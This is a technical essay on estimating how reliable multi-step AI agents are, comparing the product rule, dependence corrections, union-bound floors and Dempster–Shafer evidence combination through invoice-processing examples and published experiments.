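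Suppose the invoice agent looks up the contract under the name of the supplier it matched. If it matches the wrong supplier, it opens the wrong contract and gets the terms wrong too. Out of 100 invoices, 10 have the wrong supplier and 20 have the wrong terms, including all 10 with the wrong supplier. Of the 90 with the right supplier, 80 also have the right terms, so the factor for the terms should be 80/90, or 0.889, instead of 0.80. If the other two steps fail independently, the chance of a correct payment is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.889 × 0.99 = 0.752. The company's threshold is 0.75, so it would pay this invoice automatically, whereas under the product rule it would go to a person.

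The 0.80 could also have been the agent's confidence in the terms *given the right supplier*, in which case it was already conditional and 0.677 is correct. A developer can therefore remove much of the problem by asking for the conditional number, for example with "Assuming everything so far is right, how likely is this step to be right?" A model that takes its earlier outputs for granted may already be answering that question, but the developer can't be sure that it is.

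### Two steps and a correlation

For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Lin and colleagues write the effect of dependence as a correction to the product:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is positive if the steps tend to fail on the same trajectories and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. With two steps at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, so both succeed 85.5% of the time instead of 81%. In 100 trajectories, each step still fails 10 times on average. But both fail on the same trajectory 5.5 times on average, instead of once if they were independent, so more trajectories have no failure at all.

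When steps are reliable, positive dependence can raise the chance that they all succeed much further above the product than negative dependence can lower it below. Two steps at 0.9 can both succeed between 80% and 90% of the time, and their product is 0.81. So if the product for a few reliable steps turns out far too high, negative dependence can't be the main reason, and the step confidences were probably too high.

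Lin and colleagues' coin example shows this formula at its two extremes, correlations of 1 and −1. They use the example to prove their Proposition 1, that multiplying the confidences of perfectly calibrated steps can give a miscalibrated result.

With three or more steps, each step's success probability and the correlations between all pairs are not enough to determine the probability that every step succeeds. In an example with two fair coins, step 1 succeeds if the first coin lands heads, step 2 if the second does, and step 3 if the coins match. Each step succeeds with probability 1/2 and any two are independent, so every correlation is zero and the product rule gives 1/8. But all three succeed when both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4. If step 3 instead succeeds when the coins differ, the correlations are still zero, but all three steps never succeed together.

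### Where the dependence comes from

Some dependence arises because an error makes later errors more likely. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 90% of the time after a success but only 50% after a failure. The second step's overall success rate is then 0.86, so the product rule gives 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.774. The true probability that both steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The product rule's estimate is too low because the 0.86 includes runs in which the first step failed, and the second step can't rescue those runs.

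*Beyond pass@1* (2026) treats positive correlation as a reason for success to fall *faster* than multiplication predicts. It covers ten models and 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. Multiplication predicts a success rate of 0.758 to the fourth power, or 33%, on tasks about four times as long, but the actual rate was 22.2%. Errors that lead to more errors can't explain this shortfall, for the reason just given. More likely, the steps in long tasks are less reliable from the start. This would fit the paper's finding that DeepSeek V3's early failure rate rises from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones. The shortfall also doesn't appear in the average across all ten models, which was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that the same calculation gives.

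Even when no step influences another, steps can fail together because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a pipeline has ten required steps per invoice, and half the invoices are clean scans and half are poor ones. Each step succeeds 99% of the time on clean scans and 81% on poor scans, for an average of 90%. Multiplying that average across ten steps gives a success rate of 35%. But clean scans get through all ten steps 90% of the time and poor scans 12%, so the actual overall rate is 51%.

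If the agent reports a confidence of 0.81 for a poor scan and 0.99 for a clean one, multiplying its confidences gives the right answer for both kinds of invoice. Dependence between steps makes the product wrong only when the confidences leave out the common cause. Lin and colleagues point out that calibration ties a step's confidence to its success rate only on average, so a product of reported confidences can differ a good deal from a product of average success rates.

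### How far off the product can be

Lin and colleagues' Proposition 2 limits the error from replacing conditional success rates with overall ones. Let $q_k$ be the success rate of step $k$ when all earlier steps have succeeded, and $p_k$ its overall success rate. Replacing the $q$'s with $p$'s one step at a time changes the product a little each time, and adding up the changes gives:

$$\left|\,P(\text{all succeed}) - \prod_{k} p_k\,\right| \;\le\; \sum_{k=2}^{n} |q_k - p_k|$$

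In the example with the wrong contracts, only the terms have a gap, which is 0.889 − 0.80 = 0.089. The actual error is 0.752 − 0.677 = 0.075, which is within that limit.

Each gap depends on three things:

$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k \times s_k \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{R} - 1}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and success at every earlier step, $s_k$ is the standard deviation of success at step $k$ (0.3 for a step that succeeds with probability 0.9), and $R$ is the probability that every earlier step succeeded. $R$ falls as trajectories get longer, so the last factor grows. It is 0.33 when $R$ is 0.9, 1 when $R$ is 0.5, and 2.5 when $R$ is 0.135, the value after 19 steps at 0.9 each. The same correlation therefore allows a much larger gap late in a trajectory.

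This makes the bound useless for many agents. For 20 steps that each succeed with probability 0.9, a correlation of about 0.13 at every step pushes the bound above 1, which is the most two probabilities can differ. The correlations at later steps are also harder to estimate from data because fewer trajectories reach those steps without an error. Of 1,000 logged trajectories with these success rates, only about 135 would reach step 20 without one. Lin and colleagues suggest that a developer with enough labelled trajectories may do better to fit a model that directly predicts whether the whole trajectory succeeds.

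### Dependence in chained questions and household tasks

To measure dependence, Lin and colleagues first built chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as successful if the model got all four right. They used mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and trivia from TriviaQA, with 150 chains per condition. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered each chain's questions either in one conversation or in four separate ones.

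| Questions | Product of step accuracies | Chains fully correct | Correlation of errors [95% interval] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one conversation | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.089 [0.023, 0.159] |
| Mathematics, separate | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.000 [−0.072, 0.086] |
| Trivia, one conversation | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.001 [−0.069, 0.086] |
| Trivia, separate | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.019 [−0.056, 0.095] |

The product did well in all four conditions. Only mathematics in one conversation had a correlation clearly above zero, and with four tests and no correction for that, this is weak evidence. Since no question needed the answer to another, the design also removed most of the ways in which an agent's steps affect each other. (These products use measured accuracies. For mathematics in one conversation, the product of the model's *stated* confidences averaged 0.84, twice the true rate.)

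Their other experiment used ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks over up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts and Llama-3.1-8B made 416, in both cases across 134 games. The simulation's built-in expert planner calculates how far the agent is from its goal, so each step can be labeled exactly. Lin and colleagues correlated success at each step with whether all earlier steps had succeeded. They compared repeated attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty would not count as dependence.

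| A step counts as correct if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| takes the agent no further from the goal | 0.035 [0.002, 0.067] | 0.021 [−0.006, 0.047] |
| is an action the simulation allows | 0.178 [0.123, 0.236] | 0.267 [0.202, 0.329] |
| brings the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 [0.304, 0.478] | 0.265 [0.119, 0.404] |

The dependence between steps varies a lot with how a correct step is defined. Under the most lenient definition, about 96% of steps are correct, so there is little variation to correlate. For Qwen, the correlation under that definition rises from 0.035 to 0.079 when the comparison mixes different games, so more than half of the higher figure comes from some games being harder than others.

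Even this weak dependence adds up over many steps. Under the lenient definition, Qwen's chance of 20 correct steps in a row was 0.622, while the product of the step success rates was 0.490. Over 50 steps, the actual chance was 0.274 and the product was 0.139, about half as large. The bound allowed an error of 0.233 at 20 steps and 0.757 at 50, where it was almost useless. The product was still a much better estimate than the minimum. Success rates whose product over 20 steps is 0.490 average about 0.965, and the lowest of them would have been a very poor estimate of 0.622.

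ALFWorld is one simulated benchmark and both models are small, so these numbers may not carry over to a large commercial agent. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, at least for agents whose later steps build on earlier results.

### A constant failure rate

If each step fails with the same probability $\lambda$ whenever all earlier steps have succeeded, the chain rule gives a probability of $(1-\lambda)^n$ that all $n$ steps succeed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the standard illustration, in which each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chance of a flawless trajectory falls below one half at 69 steps. They present this only as a baseline.

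Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted data on research-engineering tasks, with task length measured by the time a human would need. Under this model, doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord later withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because newer analysis suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds.

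Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither conclusion follows from success rates at different task lengths. In the invoice example, the failure rate per step is constant, at 1% for clean scans and 19% for poor ones. But the poor scans tend to fail early, so the average failure rate among invoices still free of errors falls from 10% at step 1 to 3.5% at step 10. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it goes along. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* adds that the data fit about equally well under a model that has no chain of steps and treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, like a chess rating.

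Zhao then tested individual steps using a chain of calculations, each of which multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. The model Qwen3-8B worked through 100 such chains, eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the first 24 steps identical in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a longer one. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

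Within the 48-step runs, failures also sped up. A constant rate would make the chance of getting all 48 steps right equal to the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B it was lower by 0.495 on average (95% interval 0.438 to 0.552). *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports failure rates that accelerate and advises planning for less than the constant-rate estimate. (Its projections are hard to follow, though. It gives an average step reliability of 0.61 and a success rate of 0.42 over eight steps, whereas 0.61 to the eighth power is 0.02. Averaging over very different agents might explain this.)

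So the product can also be too high, even when every input was measured carefully. A company that measures its agent's steps on two-page invoices and multiplies the results to predict how the agent will do on a 60-page contract is using success rates from an easier job.

### Retries and the size of a step

The chain rule gives the chance that no step fails. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can have a much higher chance of completing the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an agent that is either clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of making an error, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repairs, about 5% of runs (0.97^100) are clean after 100 steps. If a contaminated agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, that share rises to about 60%.

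These numbers are invented, and real agents may recover less well. In ALFWorld, after a first error, the agent got back to where it had been in about six out of ten attempts, but it went on to complete the task in only 10% of them with Qwen and 8% with Llama, because undoing the damage had used too many of the 50 allowed steps. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures can't give a recovery rate because the sample excludes runs that recovered fully, but they suggest that unused evidence is a common obstacle.

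The chain rule can fit agents that recover from errors if success is defined differently. Lin and colleagues describe a label that counts a step as successful if the task can still succeed after it. A misreading that the agent can still correct then counts as a success, and the task succeeds exactly when every step does. However, nobody can observe this label while the agent is working. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids step labels by using logs to estimate how often an agent moves between states, with success and failure as the two end points. Such a model can include a path back from an error, but the paper leaves tests on raw trajectories from two well-known agent benchmarks to future work.

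The product can also depend on how the developer divides the task into steps, which is largely arbitrary. With true conditional probabilities the division makes no difference, since two half-steps at 0.949 multiply to the same 0.90 as the whole step. But a language model may well give a small step the same 0.95 as a large one. Suppose a developer splits "read the amount" into currency, net amount, tax and total, and the model gives each of them the 0.95 it used to give the whole. Confidence in the payment then falls from 0.677 to 0.58 under the product rule but stays at 0.80 under the minimum rule, although the agent does the same work.

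A version of this problem arises in *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025), which splits the uncertainty of each decision into its own part and a part inherited from earlier decisions, then adds up the parts. Longer trajectories look more uncertain just because they have more terms, so *UProp* divides the total by a quantity that grows with the number of steps. The resulting score can rank trajectories of different lengths, but it is no longer a probability that an overseer could compare with a threshold.

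### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two stages, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

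Yudkowsky mainly objects that people multiply unconditional probabilities. A candidate who has won four stages is stronger than he had seemed, so estimates of his chances in the remaining stages should rise, but people who only imagine the early wins don't raise them enough. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

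His harshest example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he saw only one plausible route to revival. He conceded that people find it very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully account for them. But he defended the method in general because it makes people think through the steps, and businesses use it successfully to predict what share of potential customers will complete each stage of a purchase. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) is more critical of the method and argues that its estimates are systematically too low even when the probabilities are conditional.

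Multiplying conditional probabilities can't itself be a fallacy, since the chain rule is a theorem. The dispute is about the inputs. A political forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps went well, but a company with logs can select the invoices where the first three steps succeeded and count how often the fourth did too. Without such logs the main objection often holds, as in ALFWorld, where unconditional success rates gave 0.490 instead of 0.622. The objection about other routes holds for any agent that can retry, and for any pipeline that multiplies the probabilities of corroborating sources as if each source were required.

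Cautious estimates for each step can indeed make the product much too low. If 20 steps each succeed 99% of the time and someone cautiously estimates 95%, the product drops from 0.82 to 0.36. Language models, however, usually seem to overestimate their success, as with the stated confidences that gave 0.84 for chains that succeeded 42% of the time. An overseer of an AI agent therefore has more reason to worry that a product is too high than too low.

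### The sum of doubts as a floor

Unlike the product, the sum of doubts requires no assumption about how the steps depend on each other, because it relies on an inequality called the union bound. The invoice's four doubts total 0.36, so the chance that all four steps are right is at least 0.64.

When the doubts are small, the safe floor is only slightly lower than the product. The difference is at most half the square of the total doubt. With a total doubt of 0.05, it is at most about 0.001, so there is hardly any reason to assume independence. For the invoice, the limit is 0.065 and the actual difference is 0.037.

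The company can also use the sum to decide which step to improve. To guarantee at least a 75% chance of a correct payment, the doubts must total no more than 0.25. The contract terms alone contribute 0.20, so they are the place to start. Raising confidence in them from 0.80 to 0.91 would be just enough. Checking the arithmetic again could reduce the total by at most 0.01.

The floor still holds when steps are retried, because a repaired mistake can only add to the successes. The ceiling set by the minimum may not hold, since a task can succeed after a step has failed. The floor also requires that the step confidences not be too high. If the true figure for the terms is 0.60, the floor drops from 0.64 to 0.44.

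The floor soon becomes useless on long trajectories. If Qwen's steps in ALFWorld were about equally reliable, the floor on the chance of 20 correct steps in a row would be 30%, while the actual figure is 62%. At 50 steps the doubts add up to more than 1, so the floor is 0, although more than a quarter of such trajectories had no incorrect step.

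## Dempster–Shafer combination: leaving room for ignorance

The product rule and the sum of doubts both treat a confidence of 0.80 in the contract terms as a 20% chance that the terms are wrong. That is reasonable if the agent has found something suspicious. But if it is unsure only because a page of the contract is missing, the remaining 0.20 isn't evidence that the contract forbids the charge. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the agent record evidence against the terms separately from uncertainty due to missing information.

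### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A mass function $m$ spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of these answers. Mass on a single answer supports that answer, while mass on a larger set supports the set as a whole without favouring any member. Mass on the full list represents ignorance.

*The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter on the theory and its relevance to MYCIN, describes a patient with jaundice who may have hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. Some findings point to a problem inside the liver, which could be hepatitis or cirrhosis, so the physician can assign mass to that pair without choosing between them. Similarly, if a smudged digit on a scanned invoice makes the amount either 1,300 or 1,800, the agent can assign 0.9 to the pair without dividing it between the two amounts.

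Two numbers then describe the support for any claim $A$:

$$\text{bel}(A) = \sum_{\emptyset \ne B \subseteq A} m(B) \qquad\qquad \text{pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \ne \emptyset} m(B) = 1 - \text{bel}(\text{not } A)$$

Belief in a claim is the total mass that guarantees it, and plausibility is the total mass compatible with it. If a tool puts 0.8 on "genuine" and 0.2 on "don't know", the claim that the supplier is genuine has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. If the tool put the 0.2 on "not genuine" instead, both numbers would be 0.8 and the masses would be ordinary probabilities.

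The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that belief is the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which can be lower than the probability that the claim is true. On this reading, there is an 80% chance that the tool's check is sound. If the check is unsound, the company learns nothing from it, and the supplier may still be genuine.

### Dempster's rule on two tools

To combine two mass functions, Dempster's rule multiplies every mass in one by every mass in the other and gives each product to the answers that the two sets share:

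$$m_{12}(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C) \qquad\qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

The conflict $K$ is the sum of the products whose sets have no answer in common. The rule discards that mass and divides the rest by $1-K$ so that the remaining masses add up to 1.

The two tools each assign 0.8 to "genuine" and 0.2 to "don't know", so their results don't conflict. Both checks are sound with probability 0.64, exactly one is sound with probability 0.32, and neither is sound with probability 0.04. One sound check is enough, so belief that the supplier is genuine is 0.96, and the remaining 0.04 stays on "don't know". MYCIN's formula for combining two pieces of evidence also gives 0.96.

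The result depends on what each tool does with its remaining 0.2:

| Each tool's remaining 0.2 | Conflict K | Belief in "genuine" | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on "don't know" | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Half on "don't know", half on "not genuine" | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| All on "not genuine" | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With no mass on "don't know", Dempster's rule multiplies two ordinary probability distributions and rescales the product to sum to 1. Bayesian updating from even prior odds does the same calculation, so both give 0.94.

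The differences in the table are small, but a developer who copies a model's stated probability into the mass for "genuine" can greatly overstate the belief. A tool that answers yes or no at random is right half the time. If it gets a mass of 0.5 for its answer and 0.5 for "don't know", two such tools that agree produce a belief of 0.75, and four produce 0.94, although their answers carry no information. The same problem inflates the 0.96. Suppose a tool guesses between the two answers whenever its check fails, and is right 80% of the time overall. Its check works only 60% of the time, and lucky guesses account for the other 20%. The mass should therefore be 0.6, which gives a belief of 0.84 when two such tools agree.

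### The invoice

For the four required steps, the possible answers are the 16 combinations of right and wrong. Suppose we assign each step's confidence to "right" and the remainder to "don't know". The evidence guarantees a correct payment only if all four checks are sound, so belief in the payment is 0.677, the same as under the product rule and with the same assumption of independence. No evidence counts against any step, so the plausibility is 1.

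The theory therefore adds only an upper number, plausibility, to the product, and that number depends on the evidence against each step. If the agent has found a clause that casts some doubt on the charge, it might split its 0.20 for the contract terms into 0.10 for "wrong" and 0.10 for "don't know". Belief then stays at 0.677 and plausibility falls to 0.90. If every step's remainder goes to "wrong", plausibility falls to 0.677, the same as belief.

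This interval assumes the steps are independent, unlike the Fréchet–Hoeffding range of 0.64 to 0.80, so 0.677 isn't a safe minimum. The interval's upper end can exceed 0.80 because a belief of 0.80 in the terms allows their true success rate to be higher.

A company that pays invoices automatically at 0.75 or above cannot apply that threshold directly to a range of 0.677 to 1. Users of the theory often convert the masses to a *pignistic probability*, which divides the mass on each set equally among its members. Half of each invoice step's "don't know" mass then counts toward that step being correct. This raises the contract terms from 0.80 to 0.90 and gives the whole payment 0.83, so the company would pay automatically. If 0.80 was really the success rate for the contract terms, however, the payment can be right at most 80% of the time, and 0.83 is too high because the conversion counted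 missing information as support.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. In the version given in the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, two doctors examine a patient. Both assign a belief of 0.01 to a brain tumour, but one assigns the remaining 0.99 to meningitis and the other assigns it to concussion.

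Three of the four products of the doctors' masses pair contradictory diagnoses. Meningitis with concussion accounts for 0.9801, and the two pairings of one doctor's main diagnosis with the other's tumour account for 0.0099 each, so the conflict $K$ is 0.9999. The only consistent product is tumour with tumour, at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule divides this by $1-K$, also 0.0001, which gives a belief of 1 in a tumour, even though both doctors think one very unlikely.

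The same thing could happen to an invoice agent that searches two databases for the sender. If each search assigns 0.99 to a different supplier and 0.01 to the same third one, Dempster's rule will give the third supplier a combined belief of 1.

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the inputs are at fault, and the R Project guide gives the same explanation. The first doctor gives concussion no mass, which means that it is impossible, and the second rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are right to rule these out, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. A doctor who only thinks concussion is unlikely should give it a little mass. If each doctor moves 0.001 from their own main diagnosis to the other doctor's, belief in a tumour drops from 1 to 0.05. Bayesian updating from equal starting odds needs the same correction, because it multiplies the same numbers and reaches the same certainty.

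A more general remedy is to discount each source. With a discount rate $\alpha$, a source keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of each mass and the rest goes to "don't know". If each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable, meningitis and concussion get 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01. Even a 1% discount brings the tumour down to 0.015. Somebody has to choose the rate, but the example shows that almost any discount is much better than none.

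The R Project guide instead assumes that the patient has one of the two diagnoses, but leaves open which one. Most of the mass, 0.9801, then goes to "meningitis or concussion". This is the disjunctive rule of combination, which requires only that at least one source be reliable. The rule is sensible for two doctors who flatly disagree but poor for sources that agree, because it loses the benefit of corroboration. If the two supplier tools each assign 0.8 to "genuine", the rule gives a belief of only 0.64.

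*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* blames the rule itself, rather than the inputs, for giving one source "dictatorial power" over another. For example, suppose one search puts 0.9 on supplier A and 0.1 on "A or B", and another puts 0.5 on supplier C and 0.5 on "don't know". The combined masses are exactly those of the first search, so the second has no effect. But here too, the first search had ruled out C completely, so Haenni's reply still seems to work.

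Zadeh later proposed a test for whether two sources should be combined. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) recasts the theory as queries to a database. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) uses a table with one row per individual and one column per source, and allows combination only if the table can be filled in so that the two sources don't contradict each other in any row. Suppose one source puts two thirds of individuals in category A and one third in category B, while the other puts one third in A and two thirds in B. The sources must then contradict each other in at least a third of the rows, so the test forbids combining them.

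The test seems too strict. Two sources that give ordinary probabilities to single answers pass it only if their numbers are identical, and separate estimates almost never are. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, answers with a model in which masses are conditional distributions, so the restriction doesn't apply. (Both papers date from the 1980s and went online in 2013.)

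### Keeping the conflict

Other replies change what happens to $K$. Philippe Smets dropped the division by $1-K$ and left the conflict on the empty set, where it can mean that the true answer is missing from the list. Smets (1990) called this the open-world assumption. For the invoice agent, the missing answer might be a new supplier that isn't yet in the company's records. Ronald Yager instead moved the conflict to "don't know". The table compares the rules on Zadeh's example:

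| Treatment | Belief in a tumour | Plausibility of a tumour | Where most of the mass goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1 | 1 | tumour |
| Dempster's rule after a 10% discount | 0.01 | 0.06 | meningitis and concussion, equally |
| Disjunctive rule | 0.0001 | 0.02 | "meningitis or concussion" |
| Smets's rule | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | the empty set |
| Yager's rule | 0.0001 | 1 | "don't know" |

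Keeping the conflict helps an overseer most when sources strongly disagree. Suppose one tool assigns 0.8 to "genuine" and another assigns 0.8 to "not genuine", each with 0.2 on "don't know". Dempster's rule gives "genuine" an interval of 0.44 to 0.56, which looks like a fairly precise estimate of even odds. Yager's rule gives 0.16 to 0.84, which better reflects how little the company knows.

Lefèvre and Elouedi, in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm*, argue for keeping conflict as a warning. This is difficult under Smets's rule because mass that reaches the empty set never leaves it, so conflict builds up even among sources that agree. For example, if each tool puts 0.8 on "genuine", 0.1 on "not genuine" and 0.1 on "don't know", combining two tools gives a conflict of 0.16, but combining ten gives 0.65. An alarm with a threshold suited to two sources would go off constantly with ten.

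Yager's rule has a different weakness because its result depends on the order of combination. Suppose two tools put 0.8 on "genuine" and a third puts 0.8 on "not genuine". If the agent combines the two that agree and then adds the third, belief in "genuine" is 0.19. If it combines two that disagree and then adds the other, belief is 0.70. An agent that updates its confidence as results come in could therefore pay or hold the same invoice depending on the order in which they arrived. Combining all the sources together and moving the conflict to ignorance only at the end avoids this and gives 0.19. Dempster's rule gives 0.83 in any order.

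Researchers have proposed many more rules, and *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) surveys some of them. The choice of rule matters little when sources mostly agree. When they don't, the useful output is often the conflict itself, because the overseer then knows to check the sources.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Dempster's rule and Smets's version both assume that the sources are reliable and independent, as *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* notes. Discounting handles unreliable sources but not overlapping ones.

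Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, explains independence as a ban on counting any item of evidence twice. Dempster himself admitted that its real-world meaning is hard to describe, and gave as a counterexample the opinions of people whose experiences overlap. If two tools query the same company register, Dempster's rule still raises belief from 0.80 to 0.96, and with five lookups of the same entry it reaches 0.9997. (Someone who plants copies of a false claim can exploit this.)

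*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by replacing the products of masses with a joint assignment, which can represent any dependence between the sources. For two tools at 0.8, the combined belief then ranges from 0.80, if their checks always fail together, to 1, if they never fail together. If the tools are independent, it is 0.96. This range for corroborating sources corresponds to the earlier range for required steps.

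Denœux's cautious rule is for sources that overlap in some unknown way. It breaks each mass function into simple pieces, each of which supports one set of answers and leaves a weight $w$ on "don't know". When two sources support the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies their weights, while the cautious rule keeps the smaller:

$$\text{Dempster: } w = w_1 w_2 \qquad\qquad \text{cautious: } w = \min(w_1, w_2)$$

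The two tools each have a weight of 0.2. Dempster's rule gives a combined weight of 0.04, and so a belief of 0.96. The cautious rule gives a combined weight of 0.2, so belief stays at 0.80, and repeating the same lookup does not change it.

The cautious rule also handles partial overlap, though imperfectly. Suppose both tools consult the register, which gives support of 0.8, and each adds its own check, one with support of 0.5 and the other 0.6. The tools then report 0.90 and 0.92. Counting each of the three checks once gives 0.96. Dempster's rule gives 0.992 because it counts the register twice. The cautious rule gives 0.92 because it counts the register once but leaves out the weaker of the two added checks.

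The cautious rule gives up real corroboration to avoid counting the same evidence twice. This is probably worthwhile when nobody can tell where the evidence came from. *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization* mentions wireless networks in which devices pass on information without its origin, and an agent that reads summaries of web pages often has a similar problem. The rule requires every source to leave some mass on "don't know", so ordinary probabilities must be discounted first.

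*Cautious Conjunctive Merging of Belief Functions* proposes another rule for overlapping sources. When the inputs are degrees of possibility, it takes the minimum possibility of each answer, whereas the weakest-link rule takes the minimum confidence. If one tool gives "not genuine" a possibility of 0.20 and another gives it 0.45, the rule keeps 0.20, so the necessity of "genuine" is 0.80. The company ends up with the higher of the two confidences, as in Pollock's treatment of separate arguments. The weakest-link rule would have reported the lower one, 0.55.

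Several recent systems built on language models use Dempster's rule, which requires independent inputs, where independence is doubtful. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song et al., 2026) applies it to debates among models, to combine estimates of which other models each one should consult. These models have read each other's answers, and the paper is about their tendency to conform to the majority. *EviRank* (Yan, Xu et al., 2026) combines three signals from a single run of one model. It discounts each signal by its own "don't know" mass, which weakens vague signals but does not correct for overlap between them.

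### InfoGatherer: masses against point probabilities

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes an agent that asks users for missing facts so it can answer their medical and legal questions. A language model reads reference documents and assigns masses to sets of answers, leaving mass on "don't know" where a passage is vague. The agent combines all the passages at once with Yager's rule, so that their order doesn't affect the result. It then asks whichever question should most reduce its uncertainty. It gives an answer once that answer's pignistic probability reaches 0.85, and abstains if none has reached it after 15 turns.

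The most relevant test replaces the masses with point probabilities and ordinary Bayesian updating, and keeps the rest of the system. The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model and field | Masses | Point probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano, law | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| gpt-5-nano, medicine | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 64.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, medicine | 68.1 | 64.2 |

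The version using masses scores higher in all four comparisons and needs slightly fewer turns. But the legal set has only 211 questions, so a lead of 5.2 points is 11 questions. The Bayesian version was also handicapped because it used equal probabilities for every answer when the model could not extract a probability from the documents. A more careful Bayesian design could have used base rates. The result is decent evidence that forcing a language model to turn vague text into exact probabilities does harm, but weaker evidence that Dempster–Shafer theory is better than probability in general.

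Another ablation had a larger effect in medicine, which suggests that the source of the evidence can matter more than how the agent combines it. When the system used a reference document that the model had written itself, success with gpt-5-nano rose from 69.3% to 74.6%. In law, success fell from 66.5% to 64.1%, and conversations grew from 5.9 turns to 8.2.

None of these tests measures calibration. The success rates count both abstentions and wrong answers as failures, so they can't show whether answers given with 0.85 confidence were right 85% of the time.

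### An audit system and its conversion from probability to mass

*Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment with Explicit Uncertainty and Evidence Conflict* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration for UMAR, a system that predicts whether a company will have to correct its published accounts within two years. One component reads management's commentary, one uses 28 financial ratios, and one reads the auditor's notes on difficult matters. The paper calls these components agents, but each is a trained classifier with a calibrated output. The two that read text use FinBERT, a small language model for finance.

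The data cover 3,200 firm-years (one company's report for one year), of which 8.2% led to a correction. On the 640 from 2023, which UMAR had not seen in training, Dempster's rule did better than averaging the three probabilities:

| Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.782 |
| Average | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.758 |

If 2023 had the same rate of corrections as the full sample, predicting 8.2% for every company would have given a Brier score of 0.075, so averaging was barely better than a constant prediction and UMAR was modestly better. At that rate, the test set would have contained only about 52 corrections, so small differences are uncertain. The paper doesn't compare UMAR with a Bayesian method. Averaging is a weak baseline because when three agents with different evidence all report high risk, the combined estimate should be higher than any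 of theirs, but an average can never exceed the highest individual estimate.

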